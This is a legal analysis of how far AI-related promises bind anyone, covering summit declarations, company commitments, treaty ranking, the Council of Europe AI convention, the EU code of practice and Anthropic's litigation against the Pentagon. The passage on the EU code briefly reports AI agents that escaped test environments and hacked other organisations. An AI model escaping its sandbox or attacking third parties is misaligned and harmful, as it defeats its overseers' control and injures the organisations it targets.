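One promise relevant to AI comes fairly close to being legally binding. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States told a conference on nuclear non-proliferation that they would "maintain human control and involvement" in decisions about using nuclear weapons. They made the promise publicly and in fairly specific terms. But they also described it as consistent with long-standing policy, which governments may change. A court would probably want clearer evidence that they meant to give up the freedom to change it.

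### The AI summits

In the Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first international AI safety summit in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and resolved to support shared scientific research on the risks. The declaration did not require any government to take specific action by a given date, and it had no ratification procedure.

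At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and attached a "statement of intent" on cooperation in safety science. Ministers from a larger group issued their own statement the next day. Like the Bletchley text, these documents mostly express shared views and plans, so they contain little that a court could identify as a commitment under the test in the Qatar case.

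The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 has far more signatories, with over 80 countries including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, describes it as non-binding and quotes its support for "industry-led voluntary measures". The number of signatures does not change its legal status. A widely supported declaration can sometimes help show that a rule of customary law exists, but only if states follow the rule because they believe the law requires it. A text that recommends voluntary measures is poor evidence of that belief.

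The Trump administration's refusal to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris in 2025, had no legal effect either. Other governments still learned something about American policy from that refusal and from the decision to sign in New Delhi.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact since the American midterm elections, working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. If the pact were another declaration, it would need only Trump's signature but would not be legally binding. For American courts to apply it over an existing statute, it would realistically need approval from the Senate or from both houses of Congress.

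### Why the companies' promises at Seoul are not treaty duties

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also made promises at Seoul, and four more joined later. The companies said they would publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit and define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This wording is much firmer than the government declarations', although the companies described the commitments as voluntary.

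Under the Vienna Convention, only states can make treaties, and other rules extend that power to international organisations such as the EU. A company does not gain that power by signing a document alongside a government. In 1933, Iran granted an oil concession to a British company after the League of Nations helped settle a dispute between Iran and Britain. After Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments. The International Court of Justice disagreed in *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* (1952), finding that the concession was only a contract between a government and a foreign company, and that Britain was not a party to it.

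The case for treating the Seoul commitments as a treaty is even weaker, because the British and South Korean governments announced the companies' promises but made none in return. One signatory, the Technology Innovation Institute, belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, but a state-owned institute does not represent its state in foreign affairs unless the state has authorised it to.

Consumer law in Europe may give the promises more force. Under a 2005 EU directive, breaking a code of conduct can count as misleading consumers if the business has told them it is bound by the code. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect a consumer's decision. The FTC's approach to deception is similar, but the EU directive expressly covers voluntary codes. A developer could violate the directive if it advertised to French consumers that it was bound by the Seoul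 commitments but had never published a safety framework. Its promise to stop work on an intolerably risky model would be harder to enforce because the developer decides which risks are intolerable.

### How other legal systems rank treaties

In **the United Kingdom**, ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers that remain with the Crown. Since 2010 they have generally had to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can block ratification. Even a ratified treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament passes a law to carry it out.

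The prerogative also gives way to statute. In 1916 the War Office took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London to house military staff and claimed the prerogative let it do so without compensation. The House of Lords held in *Attorney-General v. De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920) that a statute already covered such seizures, so the government had to act under it and pay. In *Miller* (2017), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to three that ministers could not start Britain's withdrawal from the EU without an act of Parliament, because leaving would remove rights that Parliament had put into domestic law. A British minister therefore could not weaken the country's online safety statute by promising the United States to do so, even in a binding treaty.

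Under article 55 of **France**'s constitution, a properly ratified and published treaty prevails over statutes, provided that the other party also applies it. For many years French courts hesitated to apply this rule to statutes newer than the treaty. The highest civil court applied it to such a statute in 1975, in a case about a tax on instant coffee imported from the Netherlands, and the highest administrative court accepted the principle in 1989. French courts still rank the constitution above treaties.

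In **the Netherlands**, courts must set aside a statute that conflicts with a treaty provision if the provision can bind everyone directly, without further legislation. But they may not strike down an act of parliament for violating the constitution, so a treaty can give a citizen a stronger argument against a statute than the constitution does.

**Germany** is closer to the American position. Its parliament approves important treaties by statute, which gives them the rank of a statute. In 2015 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a tax provision that departed from an older tax treaty with Turkey. The judges accepted that the change could put Germany in breach of international law, but reasoned that one parliament may not bind the next. General rules of customary international law, however, rank above German statutes.

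**The European Union** ranks its international agreements below its founding treaties and above its ordinary legislation, such as the AI Act. Someone who asks a court to set aside legislation that conflicts with an agreement must usually also show that the agreement is precise enough and suitable for courts to apply. EU judges have mostly refused to set legislation aside for conflicting with World Trade Organization rules.

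Suppose all five had joined a treaty requiring a government test of every frontier model, and their legislatures later exempted small developers. A small developer asks a court to excuse it from the test.

| Legal system | Rule the court would probably apply | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The exemption | None; even a statute that carried out the treaty would normally yield to the later one |
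| France | The treaty | France has ratified and published it, and the provision is precise enough |
| Netherlands | The treaty | The provision can bind everyone directly |
| Germany | The exemption | The court cannot reasonably read the exemption to fit the treaty |
| European Union | The treaty | The provision is precise enough and suitable for courts to apply |

The French and Dutch rules rarely let the executive overrule the legislature. The French parliament must approve any treaty that changes a statute, and the Dutch parliament approves most treaties. The European Parliament must also consent to most important EU agreements. Few democracies let a president or minister override a statute without the legislature's approval.

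In 1991 the European Commission, the EU's executive, signed an agreement with the United States on enforcing competition law. France complained that only the Council, which represents the member governments, could conclude it. In 1994 the EU's Court of Justice agreed that the Commission had exceeded its powers and annulled its decision, but said the agreement still bound the European side internationally, much as in the Maroua case. The Council later approved the agreement.

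France sued again over guidelines on regulatory cooperation that the Commission had negotiated with American officials, and lost in 2004. The officials had not meant the guidelines to be binding, so the Commission had not used the Council's treaty-making power. The Court warned that calling a text non-binding does not automatically give the Commission authority to adopt it.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

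Governments have written one binding treaty specifically on AI, but it is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Countries outside Europe can join.

A country that joins the convention must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* gives the examples of preventing the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and telling users when AI has generated content. Governments must also assess and reduce risks, provide remedies for people whose rights AI has violated, and consider whether some uses need a ban. They have a lot of freedom in how they do this. The convention exempts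 national security and defence, and largely exempts research on systems not yet in use.

The Council of Europe's AI convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's main principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, connects the treatment of private actors to the setting of the negotiations. Governments have chosen differently so far, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway said it would apply the main duties to private companies, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the main duties by enforcing its AI Act.

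Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. "Exemption" is slightly too strong, since every party must address the risks from private companies in some way. But if a government chose weak measures, it would be difficult to make it do more. The convention has no court or fines, though a conference of the parties would review how governments carry it out.

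Albania became the convention's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have also signed. Only the EU had ratified it by 23 October, and it did so on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed, according to LexBlog. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the other four ratifications must come from countries that are. Even if all four had come on 24 October, the convention could not have entered into force before February 2027.

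Signing does have a small legal effect. Under article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis drawing on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, concludes that a signature is less than full legal commitment but more than a political gesture. The difference between the two is probably small here, because a government would have to do something extreme to defeat the purpose of such a flexible treaty. Declining to regulate AI companies would not normally be enough. A signatory can end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to join, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

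### The EU code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is capable enough to fall into the stricter group if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

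Independent experts drafted the code, which the EU published in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all suppliers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter is for suppliers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). Nvidia, which signed Trump's Accord, is not on the list.

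Until the EU adopts a formal technical standard, a company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. For these companies, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. Meta, which has not signed, has the same duties under the Act but must prove compliance another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. Companies that have not signed may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

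A company's signature on the code is best understood as a statement of how it plans to meet duties it already has. The Commission's wording can confuse readers about this, because it asks for a signature from someone with "sufficient authority to bind the provider" but explains elsewhere that the code "does not impose obligations". A company may withdraw at any time, but it would lose the easier way of proving compliance and would still have all the same duties.

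A company that breaks the code can be fined only if the Commission finds that it intentionally or negligently broke the Act, or failed to cooperate with an investigation. The maximum fine under the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million. The Commission must take promises in the code into account when it sets the amount. Bertuzzi reported a general expectation that signatories would face smaller fines, though the Act does not expressly provide for a reduction.

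A signatory that skips a safety evaluation it promised under the code may still have complied with the Act if it did an equally good evaluation of another kind. If it did nothing instead, the omission would be evidence that it had not done the systemic risk assessment the Act requires.

The Commission gained the power to impose these fines on 2 August 2026, and its first major test may involve two companies that signed the code. The Commission is planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies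 as probes loom*).

The companies could argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could answer that the duty to assess systemic risk expressly covers risks from a model's development. OpenAI could add that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the power to fine took effect, although the underlying duties had applied since August 2025. If the exemption covers the tests, the Commission could not fine the companies merely because they signed the code, since it can fine them only under the Act.

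## Getting a conflict before a court

The European Commission can open a case against an AI developer on its own initiative. American courts can act only when someone sues, and the company that made a commitment often has good reasons not to. Nvidia and AMD could have challenged the payments for export licences, but they might have lost the licences by doing so. Anthropic got the June 2026 controls lifted in 18 days without suing. Companies may also fear retaliation. Under Trump's June order, developers can apparently release a model over the government's objections, but the Brennan Center notes that they know doing so could bring legal and financial trouble.

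If the company does not object, only outsiders can bring the case, and many of them lack standing to sue. An unlawful arrangement can therefore continue for years without any judge approving it.

### Standing

A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which requires showing a concrete injury that the challenged act caused and that a ruling would probably relieve. Showing that the government is breaking the law is not enough by itself.

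Dong argues that many businesses could meet this test in a challenge to the licence payments. Huawei and Cambricon sell chips in China and face more competition when American chips arrive. Cloud companies such as Oracle rent computing power to Chinese customers, who may rent less if they can buy chips. The D.C. Circuit has accepted a similar argument from oil companies, letting them challenge a rule that helped biofuel producers. American buyers might also sue if Chinese orders delayed their chips or raised the price.

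The licences hurt these businesses, but the alleged illegality is in the payment. If a court cancelled only the payment, Chinese companies would still get the chips. Dong replies that Trump's remarks suggest he would not have approved the licences without the money. That is a fair reading of the remarks, but a judge might hesitate to predict what a president would do next. Nvidia decided in November to stop shipping, so a competitor would now also have to find another exporter that is still selling.

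For a customer or a state, the injury would come from the payment itself. In *General Motors v. Tracy* (1997), the Supreme Court let a buyer of natural gas challenge a tax that favoured some sellers over others, although that buyer owed the tax itself. Chinese chip buyers would have a weaker case if Nvidia absorbed the cost. Nvidia warned that it might be unable to pass on some or all of the 15% payment, and later reported that it had been unable to pass on any of the tariff. Dong also doubts that the buyers would want to sue, since they would probably accept a higher price to get the chips.

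A state could argue that the payments reduce Nvidia's taxable profit. If they cut that profit by $150 million and California attributed 10% of Nvidia's sales to itself, the state would lose about $1.3 million at its 8.84% corporate tax rate. The Supreme Court let Wyoming sue over lost coal tax revenue in 1992, but in *United States v. Texas* (2023) it warned that a federal policy's indirect effect on a state's revenue is a weaker basis for standing. Almost any federal policy that lowers profits has such an effect.

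### No right to sue under an executive order

A plaintiff with standing also needs a legal claim, and an agency's failure to follow an executive order rarely provides one. In *Independent Meat Packers Association v. Butz* (1975), meat packers challenged new beef grading rules partly because the Agriculture Department had not properly assessed their effect on inflation, as an order by Gerald Ford required. The Eighth Circuit held that the order was a tool for managing agencies and that private parties could not enforce it. The disclaimers in modern orders have the same effect. A developer therefore could not use Trump's June order to make the National Security Agency test a competitor's model.

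A person or company harmed by an unlawful order can still sue the officials who carry it out, as the steel companies did in *Youngstown*. Plaintiffs normally name those officials as defendants rather than the President, because courts are very reluctant to issue an order against a president personally.

### ECRA and the ultra vires claim

Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which lets courts set aside agency actions that are unlawful, badly reasoned or taken without a required procedure. Congress exempted BIS's actions under ECRA from most of the APA, so a plaintiff cannot use it to argue that BIS misjudged the danger from Fable or failed to explain its decision.

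Constitutional claims can proceed even when APA review is unavailable. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee who told the agency he was gay. The Supreme Court held that he could not challenge the dismissal under the APA but could pursue his constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly barred them. An exporter could likewise bring an Export Clause claim against BIS.

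Dong also treats the licence payments as a constitutional violation because only Congress may tax. The government would probably answer with *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

An ultra vires claim may also survive. In the leading example, *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), the National Labor Relations Board had put professional employees in the same bargaining unit as other workers without holding the vote that Congress required. The employees had no statutory way to appeal, but the Supreme Court let them sue because the Board had broken an express prohibition.

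In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court stressed how narrow ultra vires review is. The Commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. Texas and a local landowner thought the Commission had no power to do so, but only parties to the licensing proceeding could appeal, and neither was one. They argued that a court could hear them anyway because the licence was ultra vires.

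The Court disagreed, six to three. A plaintiff must show that the agency went entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. Even then, the claim fails if Congress provided another adequate route to court or closed off all other routes. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football that rarely works.

The ban on licence fees fits this test unusually well. Dong argues that "no fee may be charged" is a very clear command, and that the two earlier challenges to BIS's authority failed because the plaintiffs could not cite one. In one of them, *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing company argued that BIS could not restrict its purchases because of alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit found nothing in ECRA that clearly forbade this.

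*Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* does not obviously defeat Dong's argument, because ECRA gives outsiders no other way to challenge a fee and its exemption mentions only the APA. The bigger danger is the government's argument that Congress banned charges for paperwork but not a share of later sales. In an ultra vires case, the government may win with a merely plausible reading of the ban, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit the judge would choose the better reading.

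The fee claim is also strongest against the original 15% arrangement. To challenge the later 25% tariff, a plaintiff would probably have to sue in the Court of International Trade and address section 232 as well.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic would be harder to challenge as ultra vires, because ECRA does not expressly forbid BIS to require a licence for remote access to a model. A plaintiff would have to show that "export" clearly excludes such access, or that Commerce clearly violated the procedure for identifying emerging technologies. Both arguments are reasonable under ordinary statutory interpretation, but they might not be clear enough for an ultra vires claim.

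### Deference, mootness and the Legion case

National security claims are another obstacle. Judges often defer to an official's prediction about a security threat because they have little basis for making a better one, though they defer less on what the Constitution means. Even Joel Thayer, who supported the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, accepts that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

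A case can also end because the government backs down. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so they will usually dismiss a case as moot if the plaintiff already has everything a ruling could provide.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued over the June letter on 23 June 2026. The company relied on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked a federal court in Washington to set the letter aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party. When asked about the suit, it pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership".

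Legion had a good case for standing. The letter itself required a licence to serve Legion's Canadian developers, though the government might have argued that cutting off American users was Anthropic's own choice.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion argued on the merits that using a model over the internet does not "release" its technology under the export rules. Legion also argued that the models were protected "informational materials". The second argument looks weaker because that protection is in the emergency powers statute, but Commerce had relied on ECRA.

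No judge ruled on either argument. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Legion had dropped the case by the end of July. One of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). (The firm, whose criticism of the June letters appears earlier, represented Legion.)

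Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. When the government voluntarily stops the conduct being challenged, the case becomes moot only if the government shows that it cannot reasonably be expected to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken Yonas Fikre off the No Fly List and promised that the information they then had would not lead them to put him back on it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that his case was not moot. Howard Lutnick promised Anthropic even less, since he reserved the right to bring the controls back. But Legion had its models again, and winning a ruling for the benefit of the whole industry would have been expensive.

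### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may try to persuade companies, and they may criticise those that refuse. A request becomes coercion when a reasonable person would understand it as a threat to use government power against anyone who says no. The main cases concern free speech.

In the 1950s, Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from indecent books. It could not ban anything, but it sent distributors lists of books it disliked, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited one distributor to ask what he had done in response, and he stopped selling the listed books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor was technically free to ignore the notices. The plaintiffs were four publishers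 of listed books, so an outsider can sometimes sue over government pressure on a company that gave in.

The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the claim proceed. They considered the wording of her requests, her power over the insurers, whether they perceived a threat and whether she mentioned consequences. The NRA did not get damages, because an appeals court ruled in 2025 that the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

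Outsiders have a harder time establishing standing if the company may have acted for its own reasons. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that officials had pressured platforms into removing their posts. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that they lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate content. A user who blamed the White House for a chatbot's refusals would probably face the same problem.

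These decisions only partly protect companies from pressure to make safety commitments. Jeffrey Kessler's remark that BIS had "tools at our disposal" looks like a threat under the *Vullo* factors. But he wanted companies to submit models for testing, which does not necessarily suppress speech. A threat meant to stop a developer from criticising the government, or to make its chatbot avoid a political subject, would fit the precedents better.

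The government also cannot require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even if nobody is entitled to the benefit. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), Congress had restricted HIV funding to groups that adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme. Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) cited the case in a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

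The same reasoning could apply if an agency bought models only from companies that had signed the Accord. An agency can require an audit of a product it is buying, but the Accord also asks its signatories to say what they "believe". A company that disagreed could argue that the agency was making it adopt the government's opinion to win a contract.

### Anthropic and the supply-chain designation

Anthropic did sue over an earlier dispute, which began with safety limits on its own product. Its terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide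 the model without those limits.

Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged both designations on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the company had to use two courts because one of the statutes, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit.

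| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the 2018 act |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures, 26 March | Declined to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
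| Position in early December | Permanent injunction in force | Designation in force, request for rehearing pending |

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he told the company by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought the email made little sense if he regarded Anthropic as a likely saboteur.

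She also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government stopped defending that claim after Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Hegseth had also skipped steps that section 3252 requires, and the section did not authorize him to ban contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

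Anthropic lost only one of its main claims, that Trump's order to the agencies was ultra vires. Lin cited *Dalton* and found that the company had mentioned procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. The loss mattered little, because Anthropic's free speech and due process claims succeeded against most of the agencies. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude and left it free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

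The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 act covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court read any ambiguity in the government's favour because the case involved national security.

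Katsas relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer some government researchers. Lin had given the same incident much less weight, because the researchers were using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the act's advance procedures as harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

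Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned about threats such as foreign sabotage and did not mean to cover an American company that openly built safety limits into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

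The two rulings are compatible as readings of different statutes, but they give conflicting explanations of why the Pentagon acted. Katsas's explanation accounts fairly well for a decision to stop buying Claude. It does not explain why Hegseth also told contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic, so Lin's account of the wider measures is more convincing.

The D.C. Circuit's reading is the more worrying part for other developers, because a safety limit that a company has publicly promised to keep could now be grounds for excluding it from military contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider would also be a supply chain risk if it threatened to cut off service to the government over unpaid bills.

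On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company can keep a safety commitment if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

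Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here because the court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. In California, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and no decision appears to have followed.

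### What each person can do

A company that receives a doubtful request can ask the official in writing to name the statute behind it. If the official names none, the company is probably free to refuse, and the exchange may be useful evidence if the official later threatens the company. A company that decides to pay a doubtful charge should object when it pays. An importer generally has 180 days to protest a tariff after customs officers set the final amount.

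A company can often challenge a rule in court without breaking it first. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) that plaintiffs normally do not have to risk severe penalties to test whether a rule is lawful. But a lawsuit over the June export controls might not have ended them much sooner than negotiation did, given that Anthropic won its first injunction 17 days after suing the Pentagon.

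Trade associations can sometimes sue for their members, which makes it harder for the government to punish one company. Dong suggests that the Semiconductor Industry Association or the Frontier Model Forum could challenge the licence payments. The association would still need at least one member with standing, and a court might ask it to identify that member.

**A competitor** should collect evidence of lost sales or higher costs and show how a ruling would help. It should also join any agency proceeding open to it, since Texas lost its nuclear waste case because it had not become a party to the agency's proceeding. ECRA generally keeps export licence applications confidential, so a competitor may have to rely on company filings and the President's public remarks for the licence terms.

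**An agency official** can ask the agency's lawyers for a written opinion before acting. If the instruction comes from an executive order with a savings clause, the official can point out that the clause requires agencies to stay within the law. Federal law protects most civil servants from punishment for refusing an order that would require them to break a law or regulation, or for reporting violations to an inspector general or Congress. Many political appointees and intelligence employees lack these protections. An official who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful may also face discipline. Refusing to collect a fee that ECRA expressly bans would therefore be safer than refusing an instruction based on a disputed meaning of "export".
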